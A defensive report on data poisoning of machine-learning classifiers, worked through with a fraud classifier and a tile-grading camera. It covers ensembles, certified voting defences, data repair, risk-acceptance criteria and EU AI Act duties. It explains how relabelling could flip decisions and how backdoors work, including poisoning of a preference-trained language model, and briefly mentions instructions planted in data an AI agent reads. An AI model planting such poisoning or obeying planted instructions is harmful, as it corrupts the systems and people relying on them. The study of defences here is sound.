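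A cap forces the company to discard or down-weight honest records. If one bank supplies nearly all the known thefts at some kind of merchant, enforcing the cap could leave the classifier unable to recognise those thefts. The company might reasonably make an exception there and check more of that bank's labels by hand. Assigning complaints at random to the company's analysts limits each analyst's share in the same way, with almost no downside.

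### Training methods that tolerate false labels

#### More clean data

OWASP and the NSA both suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. After the attack on the merchant category, 50 of its 200 records are labelled "fraud". The company would need to add more than 100 newly confirmed thefts to bring the score back above 50%, even if it added no legitimate payments that look like them. One hundred thefts is two thirds of the category's normal total for a year.

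Both guides also mention data augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing records. If the company doesn't know which labels are false, it will copy the mislabelled records too. Doubling the category this way gives 100 records labelled "fraud" and 300 labelled "legitimate", and the score stays at 25%. Augmentation helps only if someone has checked the labels on the original records. OWASP adds that the extra data can cause overfitting or make the model less accurate on unusual but genuine cases.

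#### Trimmed-loss training

Trimmed-loss training leaves out the records that the model fits worst. OWASP describes one version, TRIM, which trains a model, excludes the records that contribute disproportionately to the loss, and trains again on the rest. It repeats these steps to try to exclude the poisoned records.

In the merchant category, trimming would go wrong in the same way as comparing labels with their neighbours. At the poisoned model's score of 25%, the log loss is 0.29 for a record labelled "legitimate" and 1.39 for one labelled "fraud", so trimming would first remove the 50 thefts that still have the right label. If the attacker had relabelled only 40 thefts, the score would be 55% and trimming would first remove records labelled "legitimate". But the company would still block the payments at 55%, so trimming would remove false labels only when there were too few to stop the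 company from blocking the payments.

A real model also learns from similar thefts in other categories, so the relabelled ones might have a higher loss. Even so, excluding the 1% of the company's data with the highest loss would remove 2,000 records, and many of them could be correctly labelled examples of unusual fraud.

#### Small ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The NSA suggests that poisoned data may affect only some of the models, in which case the rest can outvote them. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues at the University of Milan tested this in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (2025), using tabular data and ensembles of 3 to 33 models, each trained on a different part of the data. The attacks flipped 2% to 11% of labels, always on records that belonged to the class the model was supposed to find and were close to the other class.

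Some of the ensembles used a hash to divide the records. Others assessed how suspicious each record was from its distance to the boundary between the classes, the labels of its neighbours, and its distance to the centre of each class. They then either spread suspicious records evenly or sent the most suspicious ones to a single model.

On a set of 3,626 emails, the best approach was to send the most suspicious records to one model. Its recall, the share of spam that it caught, was 0.02 higher on average than that of a single model trained on everything. Dividing the records by hash raised recall by 0.014. On average, the ensembles that used suspicion scores did 0.005 worse than a single model when 5% or less of the data was poisoned, and 0.031 better when 6% or more was poisoned.

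Even when Bena and colleagues used perfect knowledge of which records were poisoned, the ensembles did worse than a single model on 2,034 records of molecules, with an average recall of 0.722 compared with 0.793. The team attributes this to the small dataset and to attacks that concentrated on a few regions of it.

The payment company's case resembles the molecule dataset more than the email dataset, because the attacker concentrates on one merchant category. Its overall poisoning rate of 0.05% is also far below the rate at which ensembles started to help on the email dataset. The reported gains may be optimistic, since Bena and colleagues set the thresholds for suspicion separately for each attack, and a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. Both datasets also had equal numbers of examples in each class, unlike fraud data.

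### Voting with a certificate

An ensemble can also come with a proof. A robustness certificate guarantees that a particular prediction would have been the same whatever an attacker did to the training data, up to a stated limit. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one in three steps:

1. Use a hash function to assign every record to one of k parts, called partitions. The assignment must depend only on the record itself, so that adding or deleting one record doesn't move any other. The function can be very simple, and for images they used the sum of the pixel values.
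2. Train a separate model on each partition. Fix the order of the records and the random seeds, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same model.
3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

Since each record reaches only one model, an attacker who changes the contents of r partitions can change at most r votes. At worst, each of these moves from the winning answer to the runner-up and shortens the lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives as long as

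> a − r > b + r,

or as long as the two sides are equal, if ties go to the original winner.

Suppose the payment company trains 50 models, and 40 of them classify a payment as fraud while 10 classify it as legitimate. After changes to 14 partitions, the vote is at worst 26 to 24 for fraud. After changes to 15, it could be 25 to 25. The fraud prediction holds after changes to as many as 15 partitions if the company blocks payments on a tie, or 14 if it lets them through. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number, so the company could choose the safer rule by giving fraud the lower number.

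#### How many records the certificate covers

The limit applies to the number of partitions affected, and some kinds of tampering with a single record can affect two. Altering a record amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, which the hash may assign to a different partition. Changing a label can have the same effect if the hash depends on the label.

| Change to the data | Partitions it can affect | Changes covered by a vote of 40 to 10 |
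|---|---|---|
| Inserting or deleting a record | 1 | 14 or 15 |
| Altering a record | 2 | 7 |
| Changing a label, if the assignment ignores labels | 1 | 14 or 15 |

For attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi sort the records by everything except their labels and assign them to the partitions in turn. This keeps the partitions equal in size, but a single inserted record would move every record after it to a different partition. A company that also fears fake records could instead assign each record by a hash of its transaction number, provided that nobody can change that number.

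*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, assuming the trigger doesn't work without poisoned data.

The company could rely on this if the trigger is something like an unusual amount, but not if it is a tiny payment that an unpoisoned model would also pass.

The company can calculate the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If an attacker changed 14 labels or fewer, models trained on the original labels would have classified this payment the same way. The classification could still be wrong, because even with the original labels, 40 of the 50 models could misclassify a well-disguised theft as an honest purchase.

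#### Why it doesn't cover 100 relabelled thefts

A hash that scattered 100 relabelled thefts at random would put them in about 43 of the 50 partitions, far more than 14 or 15. To cover 100 changed labels, the company would need at least 200 models and a unanimous vote. Each model would then train on 1,000 records with about ten frauds, and most would have at most one theft from the merchant category. Even with 50 models, each has only 4,000 records with about 40 frauds, three of them from that category.

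Splitting the data can make the attack easier. In the idealised calculation, a single model trained on everything starts to let these thefts through once the attacker has relabelled 50 of them. Suppose instead that each of the 50 models is trained on three thefts from the category and one legitimate payment that looks like them. Relabelling one theft lowers that model's score from 75% to 50%, and it votes to let the payment through. An attacker who knows the partitions can win the vote by relabelling one theft in each of 25 or 26 of them. An attacker who picked from the 150 thefts at random would need to relabel about 31.

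#### Assigning records by source

The company can get a more useful guarantee by keeping each source's records in the same partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting certificate to data whose parts depend on each other, such as networks. Its guarantee depends on how the method divides potentially poisoned objects among the partitions, and the same reasoning can be applied to the people who supply the records.

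Suppose it reserves eight partitions for the complaints assigned to each of its five analysts, and five partitions for each bank. It spreads its own undisputed payments evenly over the analysts' 40 partitions. Every partition still has 4,000 records and about 40 frauds. A corrupt analyst can now change at most eight votes, however many labels they falsify, so a vote of 40 to 10 becomes 32 to 18 at worst. Someone at a bank can change at most five votes, even by inventing records. This fits Bena and colleagues' finding that concentrating suspicious emails in one model worked better than spreading them out.

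The assignment of cases to partitions has to follow the original allocation of complaints, because an analyst who could move cases between partitions could influence more models. An administrator who can edit everything can still change all 50 votes. The banks' customers may differ from the company's, in which case the models would disagree more often even without tampering, and the vote margins would shrink. The company would have to test whether the ensemble still catches an acceptable share of fraud.

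#### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested their method on images. The median in the table is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct prediction.

| Images | Changes covered | Models | Median | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
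| CIFAR-10 photographs | Label changes | 50 | 25 | 90.89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Label changes | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% |
| MNIST digits | Insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST digits | Label changes | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% |
| Road signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| Road signs | Label changes | 400 | 176 | 95.80% |

Protection against insertions and deletions substantially reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding models raises the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.52%, too low for a median guarantee to exist. An ordinary network of a different design reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

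Protection against label changes reduced accuracy much less because the images were assumed to be intact. Every model uses visual features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. The payment company could try the same method to guard against tampering by its own analysts, who can change labels but not payments. The guarantee wouldn't hold if a bank invented payments. These results also don't show how well the method works when only 1% of the records belong to the class that matters, since a model trained on 40 frauds might vote "legitimate" almost every time.

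#### Newer certificates

The voting certificate assumes that changing one label is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes each model's vote would take to flip, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10, they certified robustness to a median of 219 label changes with 10 models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same kind, which shows that splitting the data among more models can weaken the guarantee. Both figures are below the best earlier result on CIFAR-10, the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with different models.

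Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind, which is consistent with the election arithmetic. Their guarantees are exact for infinitely wide neural networks but only approximate for real ones. The method also relies on settings that limit the influence of individual records. The team acknowledges that these settings may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but describes performance as competitive.

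Other work tries to strengthen the guarantee or avoid splitting the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, in a fixed pattern that allows larger certificates. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for exactly certifying standard training. Dataset size may be an obstacle, since Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier certificate based on the same kind of optimisation was practical only for a few hundred training records.

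Certificates describe the worst case, so an ensemble may do better against a particular attack than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a language model trained on people's preferences between responses, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. Across three target topics and two randomness settings, the attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time on a single model and less than 3% of the time on an ensemble of 20. For one target, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 1.49%. The benefit was much larger than Bena and colleagues found on tabular data, so the company should test an ensemble on its own altered data before relying on either result.

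### Repairing the data and the model

Repair begins when somebody suspects an attack, and the company shouldn't wait for a sudden change in the model's performance to suspect one. The NSA says that gradual changes are more likely to come from drift (a natural change in the data) and abrupt ones from an attacker. But an analyst who mislabels two thefts a week would cause a gradual change, so the company should check the labels before it blames drift.

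It can then work through four steps:

1. Freeze the pipeline. Stop scheduled retraining, suspend label changes, and copy the logs, datasets and models to storage that the suspects can't reach. Until a new model is ready, phone cardholders to confirm payments in the affected category.
2. Trace the affected versions. Find the earliest false label in the change log, then list every snapshot that contains it and every model trained on those snapshots. Check the validation and test sets too, because the company may have chosen its blocking threshold with false labels.
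3. Restore the data from the last good snapshot, and reapply the later changes that reviewers consider sound.
4. Retrain the model, test it on the trusted set category by category, and only then resume the schedule.

A snapshot can restore only labels that were correct when it was taken. If an administrator changed correct labels in June, the May snapshot still contains the right ones. If an analyst rejected genuine complaints, the correct labels never existed, so somebody has to reopen the cases. With signed verdicts, the company can start with the roughly 580 complaints that the corrupt analyst rejected, instead of all 2,500 rejections.

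The company should correct false labels where it can, rather than delete the records. Deleting the 100 relabelled thefts would raise the category's score only to 50%, which is still too low to block the payments, whereas correcting them would restore it to 75%. Bena and colleagues also found that deletion only partly restored performance on their email data. Removing every poisoned record and retraining raised average recall from 0.804 to 0.874, but a model trained on the original, clean data reached 0.914.

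#### Retraining, pruning and fine-tuning

An organisation can also try to repair the model without retraining it from scratch. OWASP describes pruning, which removes neurons that the network doesn't need for ordinary accuracy, in the hope that a backdoor depends on them. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned data. An organisation can combine the two methods, and neither requires the original training set.

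A variant called Selective Amnesia first fine-tunes the model on clean records with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with correct labels. According to OWASP, this can work with clean data equal to 0.1% of the original training set, needs no knowledge of the trigger, and on MNIST was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. For the payment company, 0.1% would be 200 records, and a random selection would include about two frauds, far too few to teach a model to detect fraud.

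These methods are also poorly suited to relabelled thefts. The false labels change how the model treats an ordinary kind of payment, so there may be no separate group of neurons to remove, and a random forest has no neurons at all. Fine-tuning could help if the company had enough correctly labelled thefts from the category. But the company could then add those records to the training set and retrain from scratch, which takes little compute for a classifier of this size and rules out errors carried over from the old model.

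Pruning and fine-tuning make more sense when a model is so large that retraining would cost millions, or when its supplier won't share the training data. The owner should still treat the repaired model as suspect, because the backdoor may respond to other triggers even if it no longer responds to a known one.

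## When the risk can be judged negligible

An organisation may have one of three reasons for not treating the risk of poisoning any further. It may judge the risk negligible, meaning too small to warrant further treatment. It may judge the risk low but keep monitoring it, because the rating depends on something that could change unnoticed. Or it may accept the risk because treatment would cost more than it saves.

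A risk can be worth accepting without being negligible. Having a second person check the payment company's rejected complaints would take about 200 hours a year, or $8,000 at $40 an hour. The insider path has a 0.2% yearly chance of costing the company $600,000, an expected loss of $1,200 a year, so the company could reasonably decline to pay for the check. The risk still isn't negligible, so the company should reconsider if a script could do most of the checking for $500 a year.

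OWASP says to accept a risk when treating it would cost more than the potential impact. Taken literally, this would rule out acceptance here, because the check's $8,000 cost is far less than the $600,000 potential impact. Grosse and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which defenders weigh the cost of a defence against the attack's monetary impact and its likelihood. In that comparison, the company should count only the part of the $1,200 expected loss that the check would remove.

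Some threats need no treatment because they can't lead to the harm the organisation fears. In OWASP's example, an attacker may be able to plant malicious instructions in data an AI agent reads. If the only concern is a leak of company data, and the agent can't send data out, the threat is only theoretical. Similarly, data poisoning needs no treatment if nobody would benefit from the model's mistakes and those mistakes would do little harm.

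### Setting the criteria before the assessment

OWASP notes that organisations commonly base their risk management on ISO 31000, a general international standard, or on similar ones such as ISO 23894, which covers AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation defines its risk criteria when it sets the scope and context, before analysing any particular risk. ISO/IEC 27005, the standard for information security risk, also has organisations establish acceptance criteria first. OWASP's summary of the process starts with identifying risks, so a company that followed only the summary could easily miss the step of defining criteria.

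The order matters because estimates of poisoning risk are so uncertain. The payment company's estimated likelihood is 1.5% a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 14%. A manager who sees those figures before setting the threshold can choose one that produces the preferred rating, perhaps without realising it.

The criteria should set the highest yearly likelihood and the largest loss that the organisation would call negligible, and list any harm it would never call negligible. They should specify what evidence an assessor must provide and who may approve the rating. The approver shouldn't be the person whose project needs the rating to proceed.

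### The case for trusting in-house data

Kew, in *How can I reduce the risks of data poisoning and data extraction?*, says organisations should ideally collect and label data in a controlled, safe environment. Many can't afford to and use the internet or other untrusted sources instead, which Kew considers a huge risk. Isaac and Reno likewise say the risk of poisoning is greater when a product's developers have limited control over data collection, as in crowd-sourcing.

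This is a good reason to think in-house data is safer than crowd-sourced data, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is negligible. An organisation may also control how its data is recorded but not what it contains, as with the payment company's transactions.

Another argument for judging the risk negligible is that few people can access the data. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that this is often true of third parties. For employees, the argument is only as reliable as the organisation's own record of who has access.

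The last argument is that nobody has much to gain from poisoning the data. Grosse and colleagues say that attackers will act only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Conversely, OWASP says that training data needs a high level of protection if poisoning it could substantially benefit a group of attackers.

This is the weakest of the three arguments, because an assessor can easily overlook a motive, such as the workplace grievance alleged in the ByteDance case. An assessor should ask who would benefit from each kind of wrong prediction, including anyone who wants the project to fail.

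### The case against

People who recommend controlled collection don't treat it as sufficient. Kew asks how an organisation can be sure that authorised staff didn't manipulate the raw data, and the NSA also warns of insider threats.

These warnings show that insiders could poison a dataset, which is true of almost every dataset, but they are little evidence of how often it happens. If having an administrator ruled out a negligible rating, no organisation could ever give one. The possibility of insider poisoning is a reason to limit and log access, and to include insiders in the risk estimate.

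The risk is lower when few people can edit the dataset, but an outsider needs only one of their passwords to get in. An intruder also needs a reason to alter labels, however. Someone who breaks into a company's database can usually make money faster by stealing the data or demanding a ransom, unless the model protects something valuable.

A more serious objection is that outsiders may produce the content, as spammers did for Gmail's filter. When they do, limiting write access doesn't help, so the objection is close to decisive. But much industrial data comes from sensors that no outsider can get near, and the objection doesn't apply there.

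The risk also isn't negligible just because an attacker could reach only a small share of the data, since some attacks need very little, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Such attacks usually have a narrow effect, but they can still do damage if the affected group of inputs is worth attacking, as a merchant category with $80,000 of fraud a month clearly is. In another system, control over a similarly small group might be worth nothing to an attacker.

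### Conditions for a negligible rating

Most of these arguments depend on facts that an organisation can check about a particular dataset. The conditions below turn the arguments into a test. They combine the evidence and advice discussed so far and have no official status.

| Condition | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| No outsider with an interest in the model's mistakes produces the content or the labels | A list of who produces each kind of data and what they could gain |
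| Few people can change the data, nobody can approve their own labels, and a log records every change | An export of permissions, a sample of the log, and a test with planted false labels |
| The organisation verifies partner data and caps each partner's share of any group of similar records | Results of the checks, and each partner's share by group |
| Integrity checks cover the data from collection to training | Valid signatures on the original records, and a rerun of the data scripts that produces the same hash |
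| A trusted set covers the groups in which errors would matter | The number of records in each group, and a list of who can change them |
| Somebody reviews new data before the model retrains on it | Names, dates and findings of the reviews |
| A successful attack would do limited harm that the organisation could reverse | A calculation of the worst plausible loss before discovery |

An organisation without partners meets the third condition automatically. One with partners could follow Isaac and Reno's advice to accept data only from verified contributors and to authenticate what they send. The review before retraining follows the NSA's advice that verification and validation are necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

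#### Which conditions can compensate for others

A team of three may be too small to have different people label and approve the data. It can compensate by having someone outside the team relabel a sample from the original evidence, and by testing the model on a trusted test set that the team can't change. Both checks can reveal false labels no matter who wrote them. The trusted test set helps only with the groups it covers, so the relabelled sample should include other groups.

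An organisation has less need to verify every label from a partner if it caps the partner's share of each group so low that the partner couldn't change the model's decisions even by falsifying everything it supplied. A cap is not enough if two partners could act together, or if one could plant a backdoor with a handful of records. Gaps in the protection between collection and training matter less if the original records are secure and the organisation compares the final dataset with them before each training run.

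None of this makes the risk negligible if an outsider who produces the data has an interest in corrupting it. Access limits, logs and hashes protect stored records against changes, but a thief's payment can poison the dataset without anyone altering its record. A clean audit doesn't rule out poisoning either, because a random sample can easily miss a small number of poisoned records.

#### Why severe harm rules out a negligible rating

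If the potential harm is severe, an organisation can't judge the risk negligible by claiming that an attack is very unlikely, because it has no way to demonstrate this. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of a successful attack is below 0.1%, it would need a combined total of about 3,000 years of operation across comparable systems without a successful attack. It would also have to be sure that someone would have noticed any such attack.

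Multiplying the failure rates of several controls is valid only if the controls fail independently. In that case, three controls that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million. But an administrator who can bypass all three will get past them every time, so the risk depends on whether that person ever decides to attack.

A limit on harm is easier to verify because an engineer can assume that every prediction is wrong and work out what would happen, without guessing at anyone's motives. If the worst outcome is a few boxes of badly sorted goods, an error in the estimated likelihood hardly matters. If someone could die, the organisation may still decide to run the system, but it should treat the risk as reduced and continue to monitor it, rather than treat it as negligible.

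### Why the fraud classifier fails

The payment company's classifier does not meet the first condition. Thieves choose the details of nearly all the fraud records, and they profit when the model misses a theft. They account for about 1 percentage point of the 1.5% yearly likelihood, and even perfect control over employees and partner banks would not reduce that part.

The classifier fails on harm as well. A successful attack could cost $600,000, and the company can't recover money that thieves have already spent.

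With more work, the company could reach a rating of low but monitored. Suppose it reviews new data before each retraining, and this cuts the chance of thieves' payments reaching the training set undetected from 20% to 4%. The yearly likelihood for that path falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the combined likelihood falls to about 0.7%. In the earlier example matrix, a risk of that likelihood is acceptable even when the loss exceeds $100,000. The company would have to keep measuring the share of fraud caught in each category and confirming that the reviews still work, because the rating depends on them.

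### A factory camera that can pass

A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 ceramic wall tiles a day in ten designs. A camera photographs each tile, and a classifier sorts them into first and second grade by surface marks. About 1,000 a day are second grade and sell for 50 cents less. A separate machine has already removed any cracked tiles, so the classifier's mistakes concern only appearance.

The factory trained the model on 40,000 of its own photographs, 4,000 of them labelled "second grade". Inspectors decide the labels, a supervisor approves them, and six people can change the data. The factory uses no partner data and retrains the model twice a year, after a review.

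Before the assessment, the factory's director decided to call a poisoning risk negligible if it met all of these criteria:

- nobody could be injured;
- the worst plausible loss before discovery is below $20,000;
- the estimated likelihood is below 1% a year;
- the seven conditions hold, with evidence less than a year old.

#### Who might want to deceive the camera

No one is trying to fool this camera while it is in use, but some outsiders could benefit from its mistakes. The glaze supplier, for example, might prefer the model to miss glaze faults. The supplier can affect how the tiles look, but it doesn't select or label the photographs, and inspectors would mark faulty tiles as second grade. If the inspectors work independently of the supplier, the factory could reasonably conclude that the supplier has no practical way to poison the data.

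A dealer who buys second-grade tiles would like to get good ones mixed in. To arrange that by poisoning the dataset, the dealer would have to bribe one of the six people with access, so the assessment has to count this as an insider attack.

#### What the controls can show

The camera signs each photograph, and the factory sends its auditor a copy of the change log every day. For sensor data, Kew suggests regular recalibration or overlapping sensors. The factory photographs the same reference tile at the start of every shift, which would reveal a moved lens or a different lamp.

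For its trusted set, the factory keeps 1,000 actual tiles in a locked store, with 50 of each grade for every design. An inspector can re-examine a tile years later, whereas the payment company may never find out whether an old disputed payment was a theft.

#### The worst plausible loss

If a poisoned model passed every second-grade tile as first grade, the factory would overcharge its customers by $500 a day. Packers inspect 200 first-grade tiles a day and normally find about two bad ones. They would then find about 20, so the factory would probably discover the problem within a day and could refund the customers.

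A subtler attack could last longer. If a bribed inspector caused the model to downgrade 100 good tiles a day, the number of second-grade tiles would rise by only 10%, which the staff might blame on a bad batch of clay. The factory would lose $50 a day, or $12,500 over 250 working days. It couldn't recover all of this money, but it could stop the loss by going back to sorting by hand.

#### The likelihood

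If six people each have a 0.05% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the chance of an attempt is about 0.3% a year. If half the attempts go undetected and half of those work, the chance of a successful attack is about 0.075% a year, and the expected loss is about $9. These inputs are guesses, but the rating would be the same if the likelihood were ten times higher, because it would still be below 1% and the expected loss would be less than $100 a year.

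The factory can rate the risk negligible only if it has the evidence its own criteria require. If all six people shared one password, or nobody had kept the log, the factory could still accept the risk because the possible loss is small, but it couldn't call the risk negligible.

### A model justification

The factory should write down its reasons so that someone who wasn't involved can challenge them. The entry below could go in its risk register, which OWASP describes as a comprehensive list of risks with attributes such as severity, treatment plan, owner and status.

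| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Somebody alters the training data so that the tile classifier assigns the wrong grade |
| Rating | Negligible, under the criteria that the director approved on 1 September 2026 |
| Scope | Version 3 of the model, trained on 40,000 of our own photographs and used only to grade appearance |
| Owner | The head of quality control, who didn't develop the model |
| Reasons | No interested outsider produces the photographs or labels. Six people can change the data. The worst plausible loss is $12,500 in a year, and nobody could be injured. |
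| Evidence | Permissions exported on 14 September 2026; a test in which reviewers found 11 of 20 planted false labels; valid signatures and a matching hash; results on the trusted tiles for each design; records of the last data review; the loss calculation |
| Main uncertainty | We assumed a 0.05% yearly chance that any one person attempts an attack. The rating would survive a figure ten times higher. |
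| Expiry | 14 September 2027 |
| Reopen immediately if | A partner or outside labeller starts to supply data; the model gets a new use; retraining becomes automatic; more than ten people can change the data; the price difference between grades rises above 75 cents; or we find a stolen account or an unexplained label change |

The expiry date is a year after the permissions export because the list of people with access goes out of date. Renewal should require new evidence, because signing last year's entry again doesn't show that the risk is still negligible.

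The price limit comes from the loss calculation. At 75 cents a tile, the subtle attack would cost $18,750 in a year, close to the $20,000 limit. Writing down the price limit is useful because the factory might not think of a price change as a security matter.

A new use can change the rating even if the data and the model stay the same. Suppose the factory began using the camera to stop the sorting machine when a worker's hand came too close. The photographs would still come from its own camera, and the same six people would have access, but a wrong prediction could now cause a worker to lose a finger.

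### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on data poisoning that apply only to high-risk systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that there are two main ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in Annex I, or it may pose a significant risk in one of the areas listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or law enforcement.

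Neither of the two example systems appears to qualify. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies what counts as a safety function, and its recitals exclude systems intended solely for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that grades the appearance of tiles fits that description, though one that protects workers' hands would not.

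Even a camera that protected hands might not face the AI Act's full requirements directly. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, the EU moved its machinery regulation into a section of Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules through further legislation.

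#### The duty to address data poisoning

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks and, "where appropriate", include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

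Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must at least assess each component, including the training data, to decide whether such measures are appropriate. On this reading, a provider can't ignore poisoning just because its network is secure. It might still conclude that a particular dataset needs little protection, and a written justification like the factory's would help defend that conclusion.

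The Act gives no figure for how much protection is enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI contracts* says the duty has an element of proportionality. Nolte and colleagues say that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and that the remaining risk must be acceptable. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for whether risk mitigation is appropriate, but as an academic proposal it doesn't bind regulators or courts.

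A business can't simply reuse its own loss threshold, because the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If somebody poisoned a bank's credit model so that it rejected applicants from one district, the bank might lose only a few thousand dollars in interest and call the risk negligible, while hundreds of people lost access to credit.

#### Insiders, mistakes and organisational measures

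It is unclear how far paragraph 5 covers insiders. An analyst with permission to change labels is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. But the clause on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data and does not specify who carries them out, so a cautious provider would count employees as possible attackers.

Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, although some of the best defences against relabelling are organisational, such as having a second person approve each label. Nolte and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Act implicitly requires organisational measures against attacks. Paragraph 4, which covers errors and faults, requires both technical and organisational measures and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Honest labelling mistakes would therefore fall under stricter requirements than deliberate mislabelling, which paragraph 5 covers.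 Since the two can leave identical records, a provider has good reason to use the same approval process for both.

Paragraph 4 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Reviewing new data before retraining would help with both this problem and poisoning, which the rule doesn't specifically target.

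#### Standards and application dates

Technical standards are supposed to make these duties more precise. Nolte and colleagues explain that a provider who follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages each to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard for the AI Act, and to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223, but following them doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

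The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, citing the delay in preparing standards as one reason. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products covered by Annex I.

The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the high-risk rules will apply to such a system only once its design changes significantly.
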